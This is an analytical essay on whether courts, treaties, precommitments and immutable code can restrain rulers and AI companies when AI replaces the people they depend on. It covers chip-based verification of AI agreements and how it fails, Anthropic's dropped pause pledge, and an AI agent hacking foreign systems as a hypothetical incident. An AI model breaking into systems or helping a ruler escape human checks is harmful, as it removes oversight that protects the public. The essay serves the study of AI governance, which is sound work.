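A president who defies a domestic court needs help from officials whom the court can also punish, while a government that defies the International Court of Justice (ICJ) usually has its own officials' support. If AI henchmen replaced the officials a president needs, a constitution might restrain a ruler only about as well as the ICJ restrains a great power.

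### When exclusion is enough

Outcasting, in which states stop cooperating with a rule-breaker, needs enough participants that the rule-breaker loses more than it gains. As an invented example, suppose a dominant state would gain 12 units a year by breaking a rule, and it gains 3 a year from trade with each of ten smaller states. If five of them stop trading with it, it loses 15 and is better off keeping the rule. If only three do, it loses 9 and is better off breaking it.

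Each smaller state also loses by joining the exclusion. If ending trade with the offending state costs it 5 a year and restoring the rule is worth only 2 to it, it will hope that other states act instead. Hathaway and Shapiro note that making exclusion mandatory can solve this problem but requires wider political agreement. The UN arms embargo on apartheid South Africa was voluntary from 1963 and became mandatory only in 1977.

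Outcasting therefore favours powerful states, as Hathaway and Shapiro concede. Antigua won a World Trade Organization (WTO) case against American limits on its online gambling sites, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations to the United States worth $21 million a year. Antigua had not suspended any when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote. It relied on the United States for 58 per cent of its imports and for its security.

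Exclusion also fails against a state with little left to lose. Hathaway and Shapiro cite Burma, which sanctions had already cut off from most of the world. A dominant state could also have little to lose if it became rich enough to do without others. In the numerical example, if the state gained only 1 a year from each of its ten partners, it would be better off breaking the rule even if all of them stopped trading with it.

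### Treaties that ask for little

Compliance statistics can mislead because states choose which treaties to join. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that compliance looks high mainly because most treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway. Treaties that required significant sacrifices would need strong penalties, which are rare.

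Researchers have tested whether treaties constrain governments by studying an International Monetary Fund rule under which members promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that made this promise were less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that these governments had already differed from others before they signed, so the treaty mostly screened out those likely to break it. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and still found an effect. The results for human rights treaties are often worse. Hathaway's 2002 study of 166 countries found that ratification often went with worse conduct than one would otherwise expect.

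Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the broadest review in 2022, combining 224 studies. They concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed able to improve treaties in other areas. This fits Hathaway and Shapiro's theory fairly well, because trade treaties create benefits that members can withdraw. But few states have ever been dominant, so averages over all states reveal little about dominant ones, and individual cases are more useful.

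### Orders to stop

In the early 1980s the United States armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the CIA mined Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice. The United States withdrew from the proceedings after the court decided that it could hear the case. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed reparations. Congress approved another $100 million for the Contras that year, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance with the ruling. Nicaragua's next government, which was friendlier to Washington, dropped the claim in 1991.

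American politicians had more effect than the ICJ. The Senate condemned the mining by 84 votes to 12 in April 1984, a month before the court's first order against the mining, and Congress cut off military aid to the Contras that October. White House staff then evaded the ban with secret funds, partly from arms sales to Iran, and some faced prosecution. International law may have influenced the senators, but many were also angry that the CIA had not properly told them about the mining.

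The Philippines challenged China's claims in the South China Sea before an arbitration tribunal, and China did not take part. In July 2016 the tribunal found that China had no legal basis for historic rights to the resources in most of that sea, and that Mischief Reef, where China had built an artificial island, lay in an area where only the Philippines could authorise building. China called the award null and void and kept the island. The Philippines' new president, Rodrigo Duterte, wanted Chinese investment and did not press the award, so even the Philippines did not try to organise any exclusion of China.

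In March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the ICJ ordered it by 13 votes to 2 to suspend its military operations. Russia kept fighting. The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that Hathaway and Shapiro give as an example of outcasting, expelled Russia on the day of the order. Russia had announced the day before that it was leaving.

Western governments had already imposed much heavier penalties, including a freeze on about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. These made the war more expensive, but as in the invented example, too few of Russia's partners joined in. China and India went on buying Russian oil, and Russia's economy shrank only slightly in 2022 and grew again the next year. The sanctions were a response to the invasion rather than to the court's order, so they are not evidence that the order had any effect.

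### Two steel tariffs

In March 2002 President Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 per cent on imported steel for three years. The WTO's appeals body ruled against them in November 2003. The European Union was ready to put retaliatory tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, and had chosen products, such as Florida oranges, from states that mattered in the next presidential election. Bush lifted the steel tariffs on 4 December, more than a year early.

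He said that they had achieved their purpose, and American manufacturers who used steel had been complaining about prices. Even so, the timing suggests that the threat of retaliation mattered a great deal. The WTO ruling allowed Europe to retaliate from a set date, and the European market was large enough for retaliation to hurt the United States.

In 2018 President Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on steel, citing national security. Europe retaliated within weeks, without waiting for a ruling, against about €2.8 billion of American goods including bourbon and motorcycles. Trump kept the tariff. By the time a WTO panel ruled against the tariff in December 2022, the United States had blocked so many appointments to the appeals body that the body could no longer hear cases. The American government appealed anyway, which left the ruling without legal force. In 2025 Trump doubled the tariff to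 50 per cent.

A domestic ruler can weaken a court by choosing its judges, as Mubarak did in Egypt. The United States could disable the WTO's appeals body by refusing to agree to new judges. The body had worked in 2003 partly because successive American governments valued the trading system enough to accept losing some cases.

### Sanctions on judges

States can also use outcasting against a court. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in November 2024. Neither Israel nor the United States is a member of the court, and both reject its authority over their citizens. By the end of 2025, the Trump administration had sanctioned eight ICC judges and three ICC prosecutors.

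American sanctions on International Criminal Court officials freeze any American assets they have and forbid American firms and individuals to deal with them. Nicolas Guillou, a sanctioned French judge, said that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. The court has 125 member states, including most of Europe, but they could not easily shield its officials because so many everyday services come from American companies. The court's warrants nevertheless remained in force at the end of 2025.

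A state that led in AI could do this on a larger scale. If foreign courts, banks and hospitals ran on its models, it could cut off the judges of any court that ruled against it, and perhaps block the court's access to its own files.

### What a leading state would still need

A state with a decisive lead in AI would need less foreign expertise, and perhaps fewer soldiers from its allies. It would probably depend on foreign materials and machinery for longer, because even a highly capable AI cannot quickly replace a mine or a chip factory. The United States still relies on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for its most advanced chips, and China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, the metals used in magnets for motors and weapons.

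China has already used this leverage. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November 2026. China was threatening countermeasures against new American chip controls, but reimposing its limits on rare earths could have wrecked the trade truce. Each government can hurt the other, but it would also harm itself by doing so.

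Force could make a leading state less dependent on others. Hathaway and Shapiro call nonviolence the most significant limit on outcasting. Nonviolent exclusion works when the excluders only have to withhold something, as in a boycott, but not when the outcast can take it by force. A state with overwhelming military AI might seize the mines it was no longer allowed to buy from. Seizing a chip factory and keeping it running would be much harder, because the factory needs a steady flow of parts and engineers from several countries.

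### Chips as a penalty

Advanced chips look well suited to outcasting because very few companies make them and excluding a country only requires that they stop selling to it. The United States already restricts sales to China. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chinese firms could also rent more powerful chips in foreign data centres. A rule announced on 16 November tried to stop this by requiring licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, which republishes other outlets' reporting.

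The United States uses these controls to keep China behind, and China could not recover access by obeying some rule about AI, so the controls are not outcasting in Hathaway and Shapiro's sense. They may also be reducing the leverage that a future treaty would need. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Once it succeeds, a threat to withhold foreign chips will put little pressure on it.

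A treaty could instead copy the Montreal Protocol and allow chip sales only to members that kept its rules on AI. This might hold most countries to the rules, but to constrain the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to be willing to cut it off too. Taiwan would be in much the same position as Antigua, because it depends on American weapons for its defence and North American customers brought in about 70 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2024. The exporting countries would also have to act early, because installed chips keep working for years.

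### Checking whether a state has kept its promise

States can exclude a violator only if they notice the breach. Hathaway and Shapiro point to treaty rules on oil pollution at sea, which worked poorly because inspectors could seldom trace a slick to a particular ship. But the same treaty also required tankers to have certain equipment, which inspectors could check in port. AI raises a similar problem because satellites can spot a very large data centre but cannot show which model it is training.

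In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed that AI chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would take a sample of chips and check whether the snapshots matched the training that the owner had declared. Suppose a state secretly uses 1 per cent of its chips for a forbidden project. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they find at least one of the forbidden ones is

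1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Inspectors would need to check only a small number of chips, even if the state had a million. But this assumes that they know about every chip and that nobody has tampered with the records. A single undeclared data centre would invalidate the calculation, so Shavit also wanted governments to track chips from the factory.

In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify compliance with an AI agreement, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. Using several would help if one failed. Baker and colleagues warned that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested, and that the monitoring powers could themselves be abused. The remotely lockable chips that Aarne and Petrie discuss could also be abused, because whoever controls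 the locks can use them against a state that has kept its promises.

Automation could also make whistleblowers rarer. A secret project run by a thousand engineers might leak, but one run by ten engineers and their AI agents probably would not.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks but have not accepted any rules that another state could enforce. On 20 September 2026, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not part of the talks. Days later, Trump and President Xi Jinping announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed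 both.

The channel can do little without domestic reporting laws. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to share. A likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. If a government promptly reported such a break-in when it could have kept quiet, that would be some evidence that the channel had changed its conduct.

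When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, according to Bessent, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Even inspectors would struggle to verify the promise, because an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a machine's plan would satisfy it.

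Both governments may want to keep this promise anyway. Neither president gains from an army that could start a war without him, so the understanding may be closer to what Goldsmith and Posner call a coincidence of interests than to a binding rule. The promise would be harder to keep if one side's machines became so fast that waiting for a human meant losing. The other side could then threaten to withhold chips or rare earths, but so far the two governments have used those threats only in their trade disputes.

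## Whether power holders can bind their future selves

When Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans involved in major military operations, each president also limited what he could order later. Economists and philosophers call deliberately limiting one's own later choices precommitment. Rulers and AI companies could precommit now, while they still need other people, by promising how they will behave when they no longer do. Such promises protect people only if they are hard to take back.

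### Ulysses and his crew

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He knows the song will make him want to go to them, so he blocks his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he asks to be freed.

Ulysses's plan to be tied to the mast needed a motive when he made it, a device he could not undo by himself, and people to work the device. He wanted to survive, the ropes held him, and his crew kept rowing because they followed his earlier order and ignored his later one. AI henchmen would release a ruler as soon as he changed his mind, so a ruler served only by henchmen could not bind himself even if he sincerely wanted to.

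Levinson gives everyday examples of people binding their future selves, such as putting an alarm clock out of reach or asking friends to refuse requests for cigarettes. Hobbes denied that a sovereign could bind himself, but Levinson thinks governments can bind themselves by staking their reputations, or by giving power to people who will want the promise kept.

### Why anyone would want to be bound

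The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why someone might want to limit their own future choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, which gives the enemy reason to believe that it will fight. Schelling also noted that companies have a legal right to be sued. Without that right, a company could not borrow money, because no lender could hold it to its promise to repay.

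A promise made with good intentions may still not be believable. Levinson cites an example from the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in which a government announces that it will not build flood defences on a plain where it wants nobody to live. People build houses there anyway, because they expect that once the houses exist, it will make sense for the government to protect them.

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use similar reasoning to explain why Britain's rich gave more people the vote in the nineteenth century. Crowds could frighten the rich into promising reform, but once the crowds went home, the rich could take the reforms back. The vote gave the majority power that lasted after the unrest ended. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, an AI company's promise to share its profits with workers would be believable only if the company gave them something they could keep after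 they lost the ability to strike, such as shares with voting rights.

### Binding oneself or binding others

The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). He thought people bind themselves when a decision they make now sets up a process in the outside world that makes a later decision more likely, so merely resolving to behave well does not count. He suggested that societies could bind themselves in a similar way through constitutions.

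Elster had largely changed his mind by *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). He now agreed with the historian Jens Arup Seip that in politics people try to bind others, not themselves. He also doubted that constitutions always have the power to bind, since a society has nothing outside itself to hold it as the mast held Ulysses.

Binding oneself and binding others can mix. In May 1791 the assembly writing France's first constitution voted, on Robespierre's proposal, to bar its members from the next legislature. The deputies gave up a chance to serve again that they might have wanted. But some royalists voted for the rule because they hoped it would weaken the new government, and others wanted to keep particular rivals out.

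Levinson collects clear cases of power holders binding others rather than themselves. In the late nineteenth century, Republicans who expected to lose elections strengthened the federal courts and filled them with judges who shared their economic views. In 1946, Democrats in Congress who expected to lose the presidency passed the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. An AI company that supports strict licensing after obtaining its own licence might have a similar motive.

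A rule that binds others can still protect the public, often better than self-restraint does, because the people who imposed it want to keep it in force. Its weakness is that they may have written it to suit themselves.

### A democratic objection

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that the comparison with Ulysses makes constitutional limits look more democratic than they are. Ulysses was clear-headed when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and enchanted when he wanted to be released. Voters who want to change a constitutional right may have thought about it calmly and carefully, and may disagree with the people who wrote it or with each other.

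Waldron also pointed out that, unlike ropes, a bill of rights needs judges to decide what it means. Judges disagree about rights as much as voters do, and they also settle their disagreements by majority vote. In his view, a society that hands these questions to a court is letting a few other people decide rather than holding itself to its own decision.

This objection is strong against detailed rules on disputed questions such as abortion or gun ownership. It is weaker against a rule that forbids a president from canceling an election, because that rule keeps the decision with the voters. Waldron's argument also bears on Alexander's AI soldiers, because later citizens might be unable to persuade or replace them as they can persuade or replace judges.

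### England after 1688

The best-known evidence that a government can gain by accepting limits comes from England. In 1672 Charles II stopped repaying more than £1 million he owed, mostly to London bankers. After the Glorious Revolution, Parliament controlled taxes and spending, and a law of 1701 stopped later monarchs from dismissing judges at will. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that lenders came to trust the government because the king could no longer cheat them.

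The English government's debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government paid 14 per cent interest on a large loan in 1693, 8 per cent on the loan that founded the Bank of England in 1694, and only 3 per cent by 1739.

A simple calculation shows why a king might want limits on his own power. Suppose lenders would accept 5 per cent on a loan they were sure to get back, but think there is an 8 per cent chance that the king will repay nothing after a year. They need an interest rate *r* such that

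0.92 × (1 + *r*) = 1.05

which gives about 14 per cent. On a loan of £1 million, the king pays £140,000 in interest instead of £50,000. The extra £90,000 is what his freedom to default costs him.

Later research weakened the claim that the reforms caused interest rates to fall. In *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that British rates stayed high and unstable for about four decades after 1688, partly because of wars. British rates moved with Dutch rates, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. They concluded that financial markets do not reward such reforms in the short run.

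David Stasavage accepted that lenders came to trust the government but gave a different reason in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003). Parliament could have defaulted as easily as any king. Many of the government's creditors supported the Whigs, while the Tories drew more support from landowners, whose taxes paid the interest. Stasavage found that the promise to repay became secure only after the Whigs gained lasting control of Parliament.

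Stasavage's explanation fits the slow fall in interest rates better than North and Weingast's does. It also supports Elster's second view, since the promise lasted without anyone binding himself. Parliament bound the king, and the creditors' party then held Parliament to the debt.

### Constitutions that change often

Versteeg and Zackin (2016), in *Constitutions Unentrenched*, studied national constitutions and those of American states and found that most democratic constitutions are revised frequently. These constitutions therefore do not work like the ropes that bound Ulysses to the mast. The US Constitution is unusual, with 27 amendments in more than two centuries. Alabama amended its 1901 constitution more than 900 times.

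Versteeg and Zackin think some constitutions contain very specific rules, and are updated often, so that judges and officials have less freedom to interpret them. Voters who use a constitution this way bind the people who work for them but stay free to change the rules themselves.

Frequent amendment therefore doesn't prove that a constitution has failed. It also answers part of Waldron's objection, because later voters can correct the text. But a text that voters can easily amend is also easier for a ruler who controls the legislature to rewrite. Some countries have tried to protect a small core of their constitution from amendment. Germany's constitution, written after the Nazi period, has been amended more than 60 times, but it forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity.

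### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies have made promises about their own future conduct that resemble Ulysses's order. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would need. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind.

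Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can show they have contained the catastrophic risks, and it promises to match them. Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the company's stated reason for the change.

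The promise to delay when ahead also lapses as the delay shrinks the lead. If Anthropic paused with a six-month lead, that lead would shrink every month. Anthropic judges the size of its own lead and may resume once it no longer believes the lead is significant. That would happen in less than six months, even if the safeguards were still missing.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" a trust that chooses some of the company's directors. Consultation does not let the trust block a change, and nobody outside the company has a vote. Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May 2026.

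Dropping the pledge mainly hurt Anthropic's reputation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He admitted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that this was the company's fault. But he pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when other developers did not make similar commitments.

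In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them to a mast. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific examples of such decisions. A critic also argued that a company has not committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

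The pledge did change Anthropic's behavior for a while. Karnofsky believes that without it, the company would not have made its models so resistant to users who try to get help with chemical and biological weapons. The work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and the policy gave them a shared goal. Karnofsky helped run the policy, so he is not impartial, but he also says he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

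The pledge failed when it was about to become hard to keep. Karnofsky expected the next safety levels to require protection against government-backed hackers, perhaps within two years. He saw no way to do this in time without something like a pause, possibly for years. He thought a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good, and that rigid promises can force a company to spend effort on the wrong risks.

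Waldron's distinction between being enchanted and changing one's mind is hard to apply here. Karnofsky describes Anthropic as having learned from a badly designed rule, while some critics pointed to the money its leaders stand to make. Both explanations could be partly right, and the people who decided whether the old promise still made sense were the ones it would have restrained. An independent body with the power to refuse the change could at least have made them persuade someone else.

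### Who controls the company

OpenAI tried to restrain itself through its ownership structure. It began in 2015 as a non-profit, and in 2019 it created a for-profit company under the non-profit board's control and capped investors' returns. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had the legal right to stand by their decision, but could not have kept a working company if they had.

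In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan for the non-profit to give up control. This time outsiders could object, because charity law gives state attorneys general a duty to protect charitable assets. Those of California and Delaware examined the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI said that the non-profit would stay in control. The restructuring it completed that October removed the cap on returns and left the non-profit with about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general obtained conditions, including that directors consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety questions.

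OpenAI therefore removed one of its limits, the cap, but could not remove the other on its own terms because the attorneys general had authority that did not depend on its consent. The attorneys general still had reason to compromise, since both states benefit from the company's presence.

Anthropic chose a different arrangement in 2023, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. It gave them the power to choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. But a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Only the company and some of its stockholders can enforce the arrangement, so a member of the public who thought the trustees had failed could not sue them under it.

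Removing the trust's powers would be harder than rewriting the safety policy, because many investors would have to agree and the dispute would probably become public. Those investors are also the most likely to lose money if the trustees slow the company down. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic has prepared a prospectus for selling shares to the public. A sale would bring in more stockholders who had no part in creating the trust.

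### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", although it is not legally enforceable. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

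The one-page accord commits each company to four layers of control, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and stops them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor assesses it, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The accord leaves open making these steps law "over time".

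These layers improve on a bare promise because an auditor or a committee might refuse to approve something. But the company hires the auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor sets a single testing method. The accord also would not stop the company from replacing a troublesome auditor. The signatories plan to set standards together, which Crowell & Moring warn could expose them to antitrust claims.

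On 3 December officials met the companies to agree on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to hire an auditor and form the internal team by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committee review compliance by the same date.

Any signatory could abandon the accord on its own, but it would risk bad publicity, the president's anger, and perhaps a push for the legislation that the accord helped to postpone. That last threat would be stronger if the president seemed willing to support legislation. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

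The companies did not give outsiders a right to sue them for breaking their word, like the one Schelling described. Consumer protection law could provide a weak substitute. If a company advertised its audits to customers and secretly skipped them, the FTC or a state attorney general might accuse it of deception. The company could avoid this by announcing, before it stopped the audits, that it was leaving the accord.

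## Whether code can bind the people who control it

An AI company can leave the White House accord by announcing that it has left. A limit built into software looks harder to escape, because a machine applies it whether or not the company still agrees. Some researchers want to build such limits into the chips that run AI systems.

### Code as law

In 1997 the American law professor Lawrence Lessig argued in *The Constitution of Code* that software regulates conduct much as law does. People can choose to break a law and risk punishment afterwards, but code constrains them immediately, like a brick wall. His example was America Online, an early internet service whose customers needed a password to enter. The password rule worked whether or not customers agreed with it or feared a penalty. Nobody had to enforce it afterwards, so no official could undermine it by refusing to.

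Lessig also noticed that code is much easier to change than a wall. He expected governments to stop giving people direct orders online and to require changes in the software instead. The US Congress had already done this in 1994, when it made telephone companies design their digital networks so that the police could tap calls. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000), an essay better known as "Code Is Law", he warned against relying on the internet's design to keep people free, because "the code is not fixed" and the people who write it choose which values it protects.

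America Online's password screen bound its customers, but the company could remove the screen whenever it liked. Hobbes argued that a sovereign is not bound by laws he can repeal. A programmer with sole control of some code is in the same position, and so is a developer who can retrain a model that refuses unlawful orders. Code can bind its author only if the author gives up the power to change it or shares that power with people who might refuse.

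### The DAO

Ethereum, which started in 2015, was an attempt to make such code possible. It is a network of computers with many owners, each of which keeps a copy of the same public ledger, called a blockchain, and applies the same rules to it. Anyone can add a program called a smart contract, which can hold Ethereum's currency, ether, and pay it out as its code directs. Nobody can edit a contract's code once it is on the ledger. ConsenSys Diligence's *Upgradeability Is a Bug* (2019) explains the appeal with the example of a stranger who offers you an investment. You would refuse because he might run away with the money, but if the money goes into a contract that you can read and he cannot alter, you no longer need to trust him.

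The DAO, short for decentralised autonomous organisation, was a smart contract of this kind. In the spring of 2016 thousands of investors put in about 12 million ether, then worth around $150 million, and planned to vote on which projects to fund. Under the DAO's terms, its code took precedence over any description of it in ordinary language.

On 17 June someone exploited a mistake in the code. When investors withdrew their share, the contract sent the ether first and reduced their recorded balance afterwards. The attacker wrote a program that requested another withdrawal each time ether arrived, before the contract had updated the balance. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, which an investor's blog post, AVC's *Hard Forks* (2016), valued at roughly $40 million. The DAO's rules kept the attacker from spending the ether for about a month.

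According to Fortune (2016), no authority could return the money, so a volunteer group called Robin Hood tried to take it back. They used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach. The developers first considered a "soft fork", a software change that would have frozen the stolen ether. A week after the attack, Szilágyi (2016) asked for the community's views on this in *DAO Wars*. The developers dropped the idea when they found it would let attackers clog the network.

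The other option was a "hard fork", which would rewrite the ledger itself. It could work only if most miners, the people whose computers then added new entries to the ledger, ran the new software. Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that no single entity could make this decision, including the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supported the network. Holders of ether voted online, casting one vote for each unit they held. About 87 per cent of the votes favoured the fork, but only about 5.5 per cent of all ether was used to vote. By one count, a single account cast about a quarter of the votes in favour.

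On 20 July the new software moved about 12 million ether, including what the volunteers had rescued, into a contract that paid the investors back. Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that roughly 85 per cent of miners had switched. The remaining miners kept running the old ledger, on which the attacker still had the money. They called it Ethereum Classic, and its founding declaration promised a blockchain free from "censorship, fraud or third party interference". Anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned the same amount on both ledgers.

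The DAO's code bound its investors, its authors and the Ethereum Foundation, since none of them could have undone the theft alone. But it could not bind the miners once most of them agreed to act together, and they undid the theft.

Ethereum's users changed its software in 2016 to reverse the theft from the DAO, but they have not often made such exceptions. In November 2017 a user deleted, apparently by accident, a contract that hundreds of digital wallets relied on, which froze about 514,000 ether worth roughly $150 million. The owners asked for a software change to release it, but a vote went against them and the ether stayed frozen. The DAO had held about a seventh of all ether, so many more of the people deciding had something to lose. Code that needs a large majority to change it will probably hold against a few people who want an exception, but it is much weaker when most of the network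 wants one.

### Contracts that nobody could alter

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mix many people's deposits, so that outsiders cannot tell which deposit a withdrawal came from. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the power to change the main contracts. In August 2022 the US Treasury banned Americans from dealing with the service, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The ban covered the service's website and contract addresses, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024). The contracts kept running after the ban, and the developers could not have stopped them.

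Six users of Tornado Cash sued over the Treasury's sanctions on the service. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, because the law let it block only property. Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) explains that the court did not count the contracts as property because nobody can own them or exclude others from them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions the next year. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* notes that the ruling may not help projects whose makers keep some control.

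The government could still act against people. Prosecutors charged Roman Storm, a founder of Tornado Cash, with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money transmitting business. In August 2025 a jury convicted him on the last charge and could not agree on the other two. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that prosecutors asked for an October 2026 retrial on those two charges. They say he kept operating the service after the sanctions. His defence, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*, is that he wrote open-source code and did not control how others used it.

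Companies could also act against the users. Circle, which issues a digital dollar called USDC, froze the USDC held at the sanctioned addresses in 2022. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026), a study of another blockchain, found that about two-thirds of the trading volume it measured passed through digital dollars and similar tokens, and concluded that traders there depend on assets that somebody can freeze.

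Tornado Cash's fixed code therefore bound its makers to their promise better than any company policy could have, and it withstood the Treasury too. But it did not protect the people around it from a government with police and prosecutors. If a country's courts ran on software that nobody could alter, a ruler might leave the software alone and arrest the people who kept the computers running.

### Keys to contracts that look fixed

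Smart contract developers have found a way to correct mistakes in their code. Users deal with a permanent contract, called a proxy, which looks up the address of a second contract that contains the working code. Whoever holds the right key, a secret number used to sign instructions, can point the proxy to a replacement for the second contract. This can change everything the proxy does without changing the proxy's own code.

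Estimates of how common upgradeable contracts are differ, mostly because researchers count different things. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (2024) found that upgradeable proxies made up only 3 per cent of 44 million contracts. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) found that 14.2 per cent of about 50 million contracts were proxies, and that about a third of a sample of these allowed upgrades. That implies roughly 5 per cent of contracts were upgradeable, which is close to the first estimate. These figures understate how much people rely on proxies, because many contracts are hardly ever used. Over 20 per cent of Ethereum transactions in 2022 involved a proxy, although many of those proxies could not be upgraded.

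Developers seldom use their power to upgrade contracts. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) identified 830,387 upgradeable contracts on two blockchains and found that developers had changed only about 10 per cent of them. This should not reassure users much if one person holds the power. Among 7,470 upgradeable systems on Ethereum in 2020 and 2021, a single key could change 48 per cent. Another 13 per cent required several keys, but one person may hold all of them.

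The lending service Bent Finance lost about $12 million when someone with its key, either a hacker or an insider, installed code that sent customers' money to a private account.

*Rectifying Administrated ERC20 Tokens* (2021) proposes splitting the administrator's key among several parties and delaying every change for a set period after it is announced. Users who dislike a change could then sell their tokens before it takes effect. That option is open to customers of a lending service but not to people living under an automated police force.

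### Limits built into chips

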